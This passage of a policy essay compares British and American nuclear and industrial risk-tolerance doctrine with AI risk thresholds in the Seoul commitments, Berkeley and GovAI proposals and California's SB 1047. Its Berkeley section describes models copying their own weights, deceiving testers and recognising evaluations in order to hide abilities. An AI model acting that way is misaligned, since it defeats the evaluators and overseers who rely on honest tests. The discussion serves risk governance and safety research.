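The ministers' statement uses the word "severe" but not "intolerable". Severity mostly concerns how bad a harm would be, while whether a risk is tolerable also depends on how likely the harm is and what people get in return. The failure of a large dam would be severe, yet people live below dams because failures are rare and the dams are useful. Governments could therefore agree on which risks from AI are severe without agreeing on how much of those risks to accept.

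### From a coal mine to a nuclear reactor

The British doctrine grew out of a legal duty in coal mining. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow sued after the side of an underground roadway collapsed and killed her husband. The law required mine owners to keep roadways secure unless this was not "reasonably practicable", and the Board relied on that exception. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Asquith explained that the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. An owner could escape liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. The Board had not shown this, and the widow won.

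The judgment favoured safety, because a precaution could be compulsory even if it cost somewhat more than it was worth. It also required the owner to prove that enough had been done. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 applied the same test to nearly all employers, who must protect their workers and anyone else their work might endanger "so far as is reasonably practicable". If prosecuted, they must prove that they could not reasonably have done more.

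Neither the judgment nor the Act set a level of risk that was unacceptable regardless of the cost of reducing it. That question came up when Sir Frank Layfield led the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station planned for the Suffolk coast, from January 1983 to March 1985. In his report, *Sizewell B Public Inquiry* (Layfield, 1987), he found that the electricity board proposing the station and the inspectors who would license it used safety criteria that did not match, and he asked them to remove the avoidable inconsistencies. He also recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then regulated nuclear sites as well as workplaces, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk, because "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk".

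The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which HSE revised in 1992 after public comment and another inquiry, at Hinkley Point. HSE admitted that it was new to discuss "tolerable" risk in public. Many experts had thought the numbers too uncertain and too difficult for most people, and some had thought that people only wanted to hear that there was no risk. HSE instead held that experts should not make the final judgement alone, because it also belonged to the people who had to bear the risk.

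HSE also distinguished "tolerable" risks from "acceptable" ones, which people are prepared to take more or less as they are. People live with a tolerable risk for the sake of some benefit, trusting that somebody is controlling it properly and expecting it to be reduced further where possible.

### The bands and their figures

In HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), the regulator extended the approach from nuclear power to all the work it oversaw. It sorted risks into three bands, for which it used these yearly chances of death for one person:

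| Band | Workers | Members of the public | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits |
| Tolerable if ALARP | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate, and keep it under review |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Keep the existing controls working |

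HSE justified these boundaries by comparing them with risks that people already ran. A yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 was about what the most exposed groups faced in dangerous industries such as mining. The limit for the public is ten times stricter, since neighbours of a plant do not choose the risk and earn no wages from it. The lower boundary, 1 in a million, was about the chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home. For new nuclear power stations, HSE applied a tighter public benchmark of 1 in 100,000. It treated all these figures as guidelines, and meeting them is not enough on its own to satisfy the law.

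HSE adopted a separate criterion for societal risk. An accident that kills 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this limit on its studies of Canvey Island, a town on the Thames estuary surrounded by oil and gas installations. When it later estimated the risks from about 1,400 major hazard sites, about 50 exceeded the limit.

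HSE's criterion is a single point on an F–N graph, so anyone applying it to larger accidents has to choose the slope of a line through it. If an accident ten times as deadly must be ten times as rare, the limit for 1,000 or more deaths is 1 in 100,000 a year. If it must be a hundred times as rare, the limit is 1 in 2 million. Anthropic's 2023 definition of a catastrophe began at thousands of deaths, so a company applying the British criterion would first have to choose between limits that differ by a factor of 20.

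### One ALARP decision

Suppose that 20 people work near a vessel in a chemical plant, and that each has a 1 in 5,000 annual risk of dying in an explosion of the vessel. That risk is in the middle band, because it is too high to be broadly acceptable for workers but below the upper limit. A better pressure-relief system would halve the risk to 1 in 10,000, cost £250,000 and last 25 years.

The expected number of deaths avoided is 20 workers × 0.0001 a year × 25 years, or 0.05. In 2001 HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million. At £2 million, a round figure nearer to current values, the safety benefit is worth £100,000. The system costs 2.5 times that, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it.

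The test under ALARP is whether a cost 2.5 times the benefit is *grossly* disproportionate. HSE's guidance goes back to its evidence at the Sizewell inquiry, where it suggested that costs could be up to about three times the benefits for risks to workers. For risks to the public, it suggested two times where the risk was low and ten times where it was high. By that guide the company should pay up to £300,000, so it must install the system.

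Now suppose that the company could halve the risk again, to 1 in 20,000, by moving the controls to another building for £400,000. This would avoid 0.025 deaths, a benefit valued at £50,000. The cost is eight times the benefit, so the company may leave the controls where they are. But because the risk is still in the middle band, the company would have to move them if new technology cut the price below £150,000. If the workers' risk had been 1 in 500 at the start, the company would have had to reduce it or close the process, whatever the costs and benefits.

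HSE relies on the calculation less than the example suggests. It first expects every operator to follow good practice in its field, whatever the risk estimates show, and turns to further risk assessment mainly where good practice is missing or inadequate. The factors are only guidance, and the courts have never fixed one. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, which concerns major chemical sites, adds that a judgement of gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once.

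### Where "intolerable" came from

The evidence that the Seoul drafters took the word "intolerable" from this doctrine is circumstantial. The British government was one of two that announced the commitments, and its safety regulator had already given "tolerable" and "intolerable" definite meanings. Under both texts, an activity whose risk is intolerable may not go ahead unless the risk is reduced.

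But neither government's announcement made the connection. The commitments do not name a standard or any other industry. On the day of the signing, the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, quoted 25 people, including the prime minister, the technology secretary and representatives of most of the companies. None of them mentioned nuclear power, chemical plants or HSE.

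British officials also didn't treat "intolerable" as a technical term. In another press release on the summit's opening day, the UK government described the thresholds as the points at which companies "would consider risks unmanageable". In HSE's vocabulary the two ideas differ, since an operator may be able to manage a risk that is currently too high. Beth Barnes, head of the testing group METR, described the same thresholds as "red lines" beyond which development would be "unacceptably dangerous".

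The structure of the Seoul clauses more closely resembles earlier AI policy. In October 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a paper on good practice for AI companies. Its section on responsible capability scaling described companies that set risk thresholds in advance, attach mitigations to each one, and prepare to pause if they reach a threshold without the mitigations in place. The Seoul clauses follow much the same steps. The paper is a more likely source than a document about reactors because the same government published it on the same subject seven months earlier. Anthropic had submitted its own policy, which draws on biosafety levels, to the British government under the same heading, so if the clauses borrow from an older industry, biosafety is at least as plausible a source as nuclear power.

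In its 2023 framework for managing AI risk, the American standards agency NIST had similarly advised that if a system presents unacceptable risk, development and deployment should stop until the risk can be sufficiently managed.

If the word does have a technical source, HSE is one candidate and ISO/IEC Guide 51 is another. Two international standards bodies publish the guide for committees that write safety standards. It defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", wording that replaced "freedom from unacceptable risk" in the 2014 edition. Under the guide, a tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Designers estimate a product's risk, reduce it if it is not tolerable, and repeat until it is.

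Guide 51's concept of tolerable risk is arguably closer to the Seoul text than HSE's. HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it, and puts a band of further duties between the two. Like the Seoul commitments, Guide 51 has a single line between tolerable and not tolerable. It also uses "accepted" to define "tolerable". The guide applies to products of every kind, so people who write technical standards for companies would know it.

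A single line is the simplest kind of limit, and "intolerable" is an ordinary English word. The published texts show only a resemblance to HSE's doctrine and Guide 51. An early draft or a drafter's recollection could still show that somebody had one of them in mind.

### What the commitments left out

The Seoul text contains no figure for how likely or severe a harm must be before it is intolerable. This departs only partly from British practice, because HSE proposed numerical criteria only for "very limited categories of risk", mainly deaths. But those categories include accidents that kill many people at once, which are among the main concerns of the companies that signed.

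The Seoul commitments also lack the middle band, and with it the duty to keep reducing risk. The fifth clause asks companies to keep investing in their ability to assess and mitigate risks, but the purpose is to keep risks below the thresholds. Suppose a company's model is just under its threshold and a cheap filter would halve the remaining risk. British law would require an operator in that position to install the filter, but the Seoul commitments would not require it of a signatory.

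No regulator enforces the commitments. Each signatory judges its own compliance, and its home government may offer input "as appropriate". In Britain, HSE inspects plants and prosecutes operators, who must then prove that they could not reasonably have done more. Nuclear sites also need a licence, which a separate body, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, has issued since 2014. HSE also held that society should decide, through public discussion and representative institutions, whether to run major industrial risks. The companies promised only to explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders such as governments, academics and the public.

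Most of this is excusable. The signatories came from many countries and had no regulator in common, and nobody had estimates of AI risk good enough to compare with a figure like 1 in 5,000 a year. Requiring numbers would probably have led fewer to sign.

The lack of a duty to keep reducing risk is harder to excuse, because such a duty needs no number. A rough weighing of risk against sacrifice was enough for the judges of 1949, and companies could have promised to adopt any safeguard whose cost was not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. But the duty works in Britain because a court can overrule the employer's weighing, and a company without that check might have found most safeguards disproportionate.

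### Berkeley's attempt to define the line

Since the commitments left the meaning of "intolerable" open, researchers tried to define it. The most detailed attempt in the months before the French summit was *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025), from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley. It proposes thresholds that companies or regulators could adopt. Raman, Madkour and colleagues reviewed existing policies and research on AI risk, held a roundtable in Berkeley in November 2024, published a draft later that month, and revised it after an online workshop in December. People from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part in the two meetings.

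The draft dealt only with abilities that malicious users might exploit. In the revision the team added harms that build up gradually, such as discrimination and mass unemployment, and ended with eight categories of risk. It recommended a threshold in each, including these:

| Category | Proposed threshold for an intolerable risk |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons | The model is substantially more useful than the internet, scientific papers or manuals for planning or carrying out an attack |
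| Model autonomy | The model can copy itself or its weights to other computers, or substantially speeds up research in AI or another sensitive field |
| Deception | The model can substantially and persistently deceive the people testing it about its abilities or safety |
| Discrimination | Bias exceeds the industry's accepted standards and causes substantial differences in outcomes |
| Socioeconomic disruption | AI displaces many workers without adequate mitigation and leaves large groups with no means to live |

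Raman and colleagues placed most of these thresholds at a "substantial" increase in risk, below the level they would call "severe". They wanted a margin of safety because estimates of AI risk are uncertain and users can often get around safeguards, and they preferred "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better data. They argued that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, and HSE takes the same position on its top band. They also wanted companies to respond to small, measurable gains in dangerous ability with more testing and mitigation. This resembles the British middle band, but it has no test for when a company has done enough.

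For CBRN weapons they put a number on "substantial", based on uplift studies. In these studies, one group plans a fictitious attack using only the internet, another group also has the AI model, and experts score both sets of plans. The threshold is an increase of 25 percentage points, either in the attackers' estimated chance of success or in a score such as the accuracy or completeness of the plan. If experts rated the first group's plans 30% complete and the second group's 55%, the model would meet the threshold. If a study uses another measure, the model meets the threshold when it brings novices halfway to expert level and the gain is at least 10 points.

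Raman and colleagues chose the figure of 25 because it roughly matched the "Yellow Line" in Anthropic's CBRN tests, an early warning set below the level at which the company would require stronger safeguards. The figure did not come from an older industry.

A limit on the increase in the chance of success also does not account for how often people attempt attacks. If somebody attempts an attack that would kill at least 50 people once a decade, and one attempt in a hundred succeeds without AI, there is one successful attack in 1,000 years. If a model raises the chance of success to 20%, there is one in 50 years. The increase is 19 points, which is under the 25-point threshold, but successful attacks are 20 times as frequent as before and 100 times as frequent as HSE would tolerate from a single industrial site. The halfway rule would not catch this model either if experts succeeded half the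 time. Raman and colleagues recognise the general problem and want estimates of likelihood to accompany their thresholds eventually, but nobody has yet been able to supply them.

A model that knows when it is being tested can hide its abilities. Their proposed threshold for deception therefore treats a model as intolerable if it can tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time, unless there is strong evidence that its goals are safe. Guessing would give 50%. They call the 60% figure preliminary and point out that a model able to recognise tests might deliberately answer at random when asked whether it is in one.

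Models seem to have passed that point quickly. A few months later, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that the best models could distinguish test transcripts from transcripts of real use far better than chance, although the task was slightly different. The Berkeley team had recommended that developers stop scaling up a model that reached the threshold, but companies went on building larger models.

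Raman and colleagues cite aviation, healthcare, nuclear energy and chemical manufacturing as precedents, but they take methods from these industries more than limits. The clearest figure they borrow is an illustration from medicine. They report that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires emergency injectors to be 99.99% reliable with 95% confidence, and equate this with one failure in 100,000. However, 99.99% reliability allows one failure in 10,000. The FDA's draft guidance asks for 99.999%, so one in 100,000 is the correct figure.

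A manufacturer would need about 300,000 injections without a failure to demonstrate that level by testing alone. The manufacturer knows what to count, because injectors of one design are nearly identical and do one job. An AI developer would first have to decide what counts as a use or a failure, and then allow for users who are trying to cause failures.

### The companies' own words

The leading companies had begun writing thresholds before they signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework from December 2023, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework from the week before the summit. The commitments therefore gave these companies a common name for an existing practice, though each kept its own terms.

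OpenAI's first framework graded models as low, medium, high or critical in cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. A model's overall grade was its highest grade in any area. OpenAI would release a model only if it scored medium or below after mitigation, and would continue developing one only if it scored high or below. In the language of the Seoul commitments, risk became intolerable for release at high and for further development at critical. Google DeepMind instead defined "critical capability levels", such as the ability to significantly help an expert develop a new biological threat, and planned to pause if a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready.

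None of the three frameworks gave a probability of harm. Raman and colleagues also concluded that the frameworks were too lenient, arguing that risks became intolerable well before a company's highest grade.

Meta published its framework in February 2025, in time for the French summit. The framework started from catastrophic outcomes and worked backwards to what a model would have to contribute. Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, and would not release one that gave significant help without enabling the attack. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold for stopping development depend on what other tools are available, so a model could fall below it because somebody else had already released an equally dangerous one. Raman and colleagues had warned against using other companies' models as the only baseline, because each release would then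 make the next one look safer and the total risk could keep growing.

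## The 2024 GovAI proposal and the safety goals of nuclear regulators

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 allowed companies to state their thresholds as estimates of risk, but the leading companies had stated theirs as capabilities. In June, Koessler and colleagues at GovAI argued that companies should also decide how likely a harm could be before they would stop. They found no good general guidance on choosing such a limit, so they reviewed the limits that regulators already applied to aircraft, reactors, rockets, ships and the transport of hazardous materials. They said their review was not systematic.

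### The precedents and their purposes

Most of the precedents they cite illustrate a choice that anyone writing a threshold has to make.

| Precedent | Limit or practice | Purpose in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | One in a billion per flight-hour for failures that prevent a safe landing | Example of a risk threshold |
| British nuclear sites | Risk of death for the public unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ and broadly acceptable below 10⁻⁶ | Example of two thresholds with a band between them |
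| US rocket launches | One limit of 100 in a million in place of three limits of 30 in a million, one for each hazard | A threshold that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter |
| US reactors | Zones of 1 mile and 50 miles around a plant | A threshold needs a stated area |
| Dutch nuclear sites | 10⁻⁵ a year for 10 deaths, 10⁻⁷ for 100 deaths | A regulator can be more cautious about large accidents |
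| US oil and gas facilities | Stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons | A threshold can protect vulnerable groups |
| International shipping | The benefit needed to outweigh one death, worked out from aviation | A regulator can weigh benefits against harms |
| US reactors | Safety goals that guide the writing of rules | A threshold can work indirectly |

Koessler and colleagues did not propose any of these figures as a limit for AI, and their review suggests why copying one would be difficult. They found that most regulators had copied limits from other industries or countries. Many ended up with the same limit on the risk to one person, one in a million a year. But the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 10⁻⁶ a year for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain to 10⁻¹¹ a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Some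 of that gap may reflect what each limit covers, but a drafter who wanted to copy a limit for mass-casualty accidents would still have to choose among figures that differ by up to a factor of 100,000.

"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" suggests that AI might need its own cost-benefit analysis instead of a comparison with other industries, since no other industry may offer comparable benefits. That analysis would also be hard. Shipping regulators had estimated benefits from company revenues, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

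### Two ways to use a limit

The more useful borrowed idea is how regulators use a limit. When a limit is used directly, a company estimates the risk of a particular decision, such as releasing a model, and compares it with the limit. If the estimate exceeds the limit, the company adds safety measures and estimates the risk again. Koessler and colleagues describe this as the usual practice in other industries.

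In indirect use, rule-makers consult the risk limit when writing rules, and everyone else follows the rules. A highway authority might set a speed limit to keep expected deaths on a road below a certain number. Drivers then watch their speed without having to estimate their chance of killing someone. Koessler and colleagues want capability thresholds to work like the speed limit. A company would set these thresholds, and the safeguards they trigger, to keep estimated risk below a risk threshold. Day to day, its staff would test models against the capability thresholds.

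The 2024 GovAI proposal's main example of indirect use of risk thresholds is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose safety goals guide its judgement on whether reactors need new general requirements. The example is good, though the NRC's practice does not fit neatly into the distinction between direct and indirect use.

### The 0.1 percent rule

The NRC's final policy of 1986 contains two goals in words. People near a nuclear plant should bear "no significant additional risk to life and health", and the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. The commissioners added two numerical objectives for judging whether reactors met these goals:

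- For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the total risk of prompt death from other accidents.
- For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

The commissioners chose 0.1% because they expected that people living near a plant would have no special concern about a risk so small compared with their other risks. They did not claim that any higher risk would be significant.

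An industry method for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed with clarifications in 2020, converts these percentages into yearly limits of 5 × 10⁻⁷ (one in 2 million) for prompt death and 2 × 10⁻⁶ (one in 500,000) for fatal cancer. Since each limit is 0.1% of the corresponding risk to an American, the limits imply that the yearly risk was about 5 in 10,000 for accidental death and 2 in 1,000 for fatal cancer.

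Koessler and colleagues give the larger zone as 50 miles because they cite the 1983 trial policy. The NRC cut it to ten miles in the final version, since most of the significant radiation exposure would occur within that distance. The change made the objective harder to meet, because averaging over a 50-mile circle, which has 25 times the area, includes many people whom an accident would barely affect. Koessler and colleagues also describe the objective as a threshold for societal risk. The NRC's Advisory Committee had pointed out in 1985 that it is a limit on individual risk, since it stays the same however many people live nearby.

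### Limits that stand in for the goals

Calculating the risk of death for a plant's neighbours requires assumptions about the accident, the weather and the evacuation. The NRC's staff therefore mostly use two substitutes that engineers can estimate from the plant itself. One is the limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for core damage, which goes back to the core-melt figure of 1982. The other is a limit of once in 100,000 reactor-years (10⁻⁵) for a large early release, meaning a major escape of radioactive material before people nearby can evacuate.

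The staff took years to find the second substitute. In 1986 the commissioners had suggested that a "large release", early or late, should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, and left the staff to define "large". By 1993 the staff had concluded that, at that frequency, any definition would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the commissioners let them stop trying. The staff later used existing risk studies to calculate the frequency that would just satisfy the objective for prompt death, which was 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. Dividing the objective, 5 × 10⁻⁷, by 10⁻⁵ gives 0.05, so the substitute is adequate as long as an average neighbour has no more than a 5% chance of dying in such a release.

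Capability thresholds derived from risk thresholds could have the same problem, because a substitute can look reasonable and still be hundreds of times stricter or looser than the goal it stands for. The NRC's staff discovered the mismatch only because they could calculate both.

### Guides to rule-making

None of these numbers is a condition in a reactor's licence. During the trial period the commissioners barred the use of the goals in licensing. The 1986 policy allowed staff to consider relevant findings in a licensing decision but not to base the decision on them alone. In 1990 the commissioners restated that the goals were for general use "and not to make specific licensing decisions". A sample of plants had by then met the health objectives by a comfortable margin, but the commissioners thought the estimates too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. In 2000 NRC staff wrote that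 the policy "was not a regulation". The NRC's regulations and the licence bind the operator, and the NRC presumes that a plant which complies with its requirements is adequately safe.

The goals define "how safe is safe enough", in the NRC's words, and so help its staff decide how much more to require of plants. When the staff consider imposing a new requirement on plants that already have licences, they first check whether it would reduce risk enough to justify further analysis. A cut in core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ or more per reactor-year is clearly enough. For example, if a new backup pump would lower the average frequency from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 1 × 10⁻⁴, the staff would go on to compare its costs with its benefits.

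Since the late 1990s, however, the NRC has also applied the substitutes to individual plants. When an operator uses risk estimates to support an application to change the basis of its licence, the staff compare the plant's figures with 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. An operator whose plant exceeds either figure should propose only changes that lower the corresponding frequency or leave it unchanged. This is close to direct use, so the NRC is an example of both methods.

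Koessler and colleagues do not discuss one limitation of the precedent. In its 1983 policy, the NRC excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from the safety goals because it saw "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". The goals covered accidents, for which records of failed pumps and valves supply some of the probabilities. Much of the concern about frontier AI is about people who intend harm, a risk to which the NRC had declined to apply the method.

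### The British figures in ONR's own words

For nuclear sites in Britain, Koessler and colleagues cite the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and give both limits on the risk of death of "a member of the public" "per plant-year". The numbers are correct and match HSE's bands, but ONR uses a different unit. Its guide for inspectors, *Radiological Analysis for Fault Conditions* (2024), reproduces the targets as yearly risks of death "to a person off the site, from accidents at the site".

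The difference matters at a site with several reactors. If each of four reactors could impose a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, somebody living next to the fence might face 4 in 10,000. ONR's target for that person is 1 in 10,000 a year from all accidents at the site together. The phrase "a member of the public" could also mislead readers into thinking the target covers the chance that anybody dies, when it covers the risk to one individual.

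ONR also applies its numbers less strictly than the word "unacceptable" suggests. It calls the upper figure a basic safety level and the lower one a basic safety objective, and uses both to guide its inspectors' judgement. Most of its targets are not legal limits, and operators need not use them in their own analysis. An old plant above the upper level may keep running if the operator shows that no improvement is practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk, though ONR will consider shutting it down. At the lower level, inspectors stop asking for improvements, but the operator's ALARP duty continues.

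Koessler and colleagues do not cite another ONR target that would have suited a paper about catastrophic AI risk better. It covers accidents at a site that eventually kill 100 or more people, with an upper level of 10⁻⁵ a year and a lower level of 10⁻⁷.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues describe the indirect method in three steps: choose a risk threshold, model how a capability could lead to harm, and find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the threshold. They don't give a numerical example, so the figures below are invented to show how the method works.

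Suppose that a regulator decides that releasing one model may add at most 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more. The risk model has three parts:

- A group with the means and the intention to attempt such an attack appears once in 50 years, so the yearly frequency is 0.02.
- With the AI model's help, the group's chance of producing a usable weapon rises by some amount, *u*. This is the capability to be limited.
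- A group that has a usable weapon succeeds in killing 1,000 people or more one time in ten.

The added yearly risk is 0.02 × *u* × 0.1, or 0.002*u*, which reaches 10⁻⁴ when *u* is 0.05. The capability threshold is therefore a gain of five percentage points in the chance of producing a weapon. A company would need safeguards before releasing a model that exceeded this threshold.

If the safeguards would deny the AI's help to nine groups in ten, the added risk falls to a tenth, and the threshold for a model with these safeguards rises to 50 points. At that level the company would need stronger safeguards.

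The least certain input is probably the number of attempts, since such groups are rare and secretive. Changing it tenfold in either direction moves the threshold by the same factor:

| Attempts | Threshold without safeguards | Threshold with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 5 years | 0.5 points | 5 points |
| Once in 50 years | 5 points | 50 points |
| Once in 500 years | 50 points | None, because even a gain of 100 points stays under the limit |

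Half a point is too small a gain for practical experiments to detect. If 2% of unaided volunteers could complete a comparable but harmless task, a trial with the usual statistical standards would need about 270 people in each group to detect a rise to 7%, and about 14,000 to detect a rise to 2.5%. A threshold of 50 points would let a company release a very helpful model with no safeguards. The Berkeley recommendation of 25 points, described in the previous section, would mean an added risk of one in 2,000 a year in the middle row and one in 20,000 in the bottom row, so the figure of 25 alone is not enough to judge whether the threshold is strict or lax.

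The calculation also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If a model made such attacks look easier, more people might try them, and the threshold would then have to be lower.

### Arguments for and against

Koessler and colleagues favour risk thresholds mainly because they limit the harm itself. A capability threshold can restrict an ability that turns out to be harmless, or overlook a harmful one. Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. If a company measures cyberattacks and biological attacks in expected deaths, it can avoid accidentally accepting ten times more risk in one area than in the other. Koessler and colleagues concede that the company could also achieve this by estimating the risks consistently, without setting a threshold.

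Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to look at a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable, and it commits the company to act on the result. With a risk threshold, regulators do not need to specify safeguards that may soon be out of date. Companies can look for cheaper or better safeguards, but regulators then need the expertise to check the companies' risk estimates.

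The most serious objection is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst outcomes are rare by nature, and researchers understand poorly why AI systems fail. The information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might want to use them for an attack. In the worked example, a company would need a government to supply the number that moved the threshold tenfold.

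Another objection is that AI resembles electricity, a general technology whose makers can't foresee or answer for every use. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can limit which effects count. They might include harm by malicious users but exclude harm to workers whom AI displaces. They would concentrate on single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no downstream company could be held responsible.

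The GovAI proposal also warns that a threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. It suggests using outside assessors, having regulators check the estimates, and splitting each estimate into steps so that no assessor controls the total. For example, different people might estimate an AI model's effect on planning a biological attack, obtaining the agent, and releasing it. ONR has long dealt with a milder form of this problem. It tells inspectors not to be drawn into arguments about refining a calculation to bring it just under a target, because a small revision "does not make an unsafe situation safe". In AI, the revisions can be large. In the example, a company could double its threshold by arguing that attempts happen once in 100 years rather than once in 50, and no evidence would settle the matter.

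Finally, setting a threshold requires deciding how much a life is worth and how cautious to be when little is known. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make these decisions implicitly whenever they release a model, so it would be better to start discussing them early.

### Inform, but not determine

The GovAI proposal concludes that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. An estimate above the threshold need not stop a release automatically. It could instead require the company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. Likewise, a company whose risk estimates suggested that a capability threshold was too lax could still keep it if the capability brought large benefits or if the company had good reason to distrust the estimates.

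This caution is reasonable when a good-faith change to one input can change the estimate tenfold. But it weakens the case for setting a threshold in advance, because a company that may disregard an estimate after seeing it regains much of the freedom the threshold was supposed to remove.

The NRC took a similar position in 1982, intending its numerical guidelines to aid professional judgement rather than replace it. But the NRC was judging its own rules for other people's reactors. A company that derives its own capability thresholds writes the rules, estimates the risk and bears the burden of strict rules. The American precedent therefore supports the method much better when a regulator applies it than when a company does.

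### The missing estimates

The 1975 federal reactor safety study gave engineers a method for calculating accident risk eleven years before the NRC adopted its final safety goals, and by 1995 most operators had completed risk assessments of their own plants. In AI, the proposal for thresholds came before such a method, and companies have been slow to adopt thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% on whether it stated its risk tolerance even partly in numbers. The developer's thresholds referred to capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks" but gave no probability.

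Among later replies, the most direct attempt to fill the gap is *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), by Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI. They agree with Koessler and colleagues that capabilities are only a proxy for risk, and describe capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output. The public attempts at risk modeling they reviewed, including recent work on cyberattacks and biological threats, usually dealt with one kind of danger and did not follow the whole path from the AI model to the harm, and published estimates of risk were largely measurements of capability.

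They also found that people who attached probabilities tended to overlook the links between steps. The worked example has this flaw because it assumes that every group benefits equally from the AI's help and is equally able to use the weapon. If instead one group in five is skilled, and only skilled groups benefit (by 25 percentage points) and can carry out the attack (with a 50% chance of success), the averages are still five points and one in ten. But the added chance of a successful attack per attempt is now 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.025, which is five times the earlier 0.005.

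Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods for collecting expert judgement and models that represent such links explicitly. One arrangement they suggest would have developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a preset limit when deciding whether to certify an AI model. That would give risk estimates a more decisive role than Koessler and colleagues thought wise in 2024.

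Touzet and colleagues compare nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, all of which combine probabilities with requirements that a system must meet regardless of the estimated probability of failure. This is a problem for anyone who borrows only the numerical limits. In its 1986 policy, the NRC likewise asked for deterministic arguments to support probabilistic results, and kept its requirements for containment and remote siting. AI developers can offer little of this kind because they cannot yet explain the inner workings of the models they train. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into AI systems with provable safety properties, which would take far longer than writing a threshold.

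According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most frontier developers still used capability thresholds in place of risk estimates in April 2026. The paper lists the GovAI proposal among the possible remedies, along with newer work on risk tiers and scenario models. Like Raman and colleagues, it warns that total risk can grow unnoticed when companies measure only what a new model adds to a shifting baseline. Koessler and colleagues had recommended measuring added risk for existing dangers such as cyberattacks, though they thought the baseline unclear. If one company releases a model that gives attackers five extra points, a second company that includes that model in its baseline can release one that gives ten and report an increase of five. Both models would meet the threshold in the worked example, although the total increase would have doubled from five points to ten.

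## California's frontier AI bills, SB 1047 and SB 53

While Koessler and colleagues were working out how a regulator might set a limit on AI risk, California's legislature was debating a limit stated in words. Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have barred companies from releasing a very large AI model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or enable a catastrophe. The legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which defines a catastrophe but lets companies decide how much risk of one is acceptable.

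In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill, Wiener described its duties as "modeled on responsible best practices pioneered by leading developers in the industry itself". The staff compared the duties with the safety promises that seven AI companies had made at the White House in July 2023, and noted that the bill used the same training threshold, 10²⁶ computing operations, as President Biden's October 2023 executive order. Any influence from biosafety or another older field probably came indirectly, through company policies such as Anthropic's.

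### What counted as a critical harm

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. That was about ten times the computing power behind the largest models of early 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June version, lists four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
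- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting on its own in a way that would be a serious or violent felony if a person did it;
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity.

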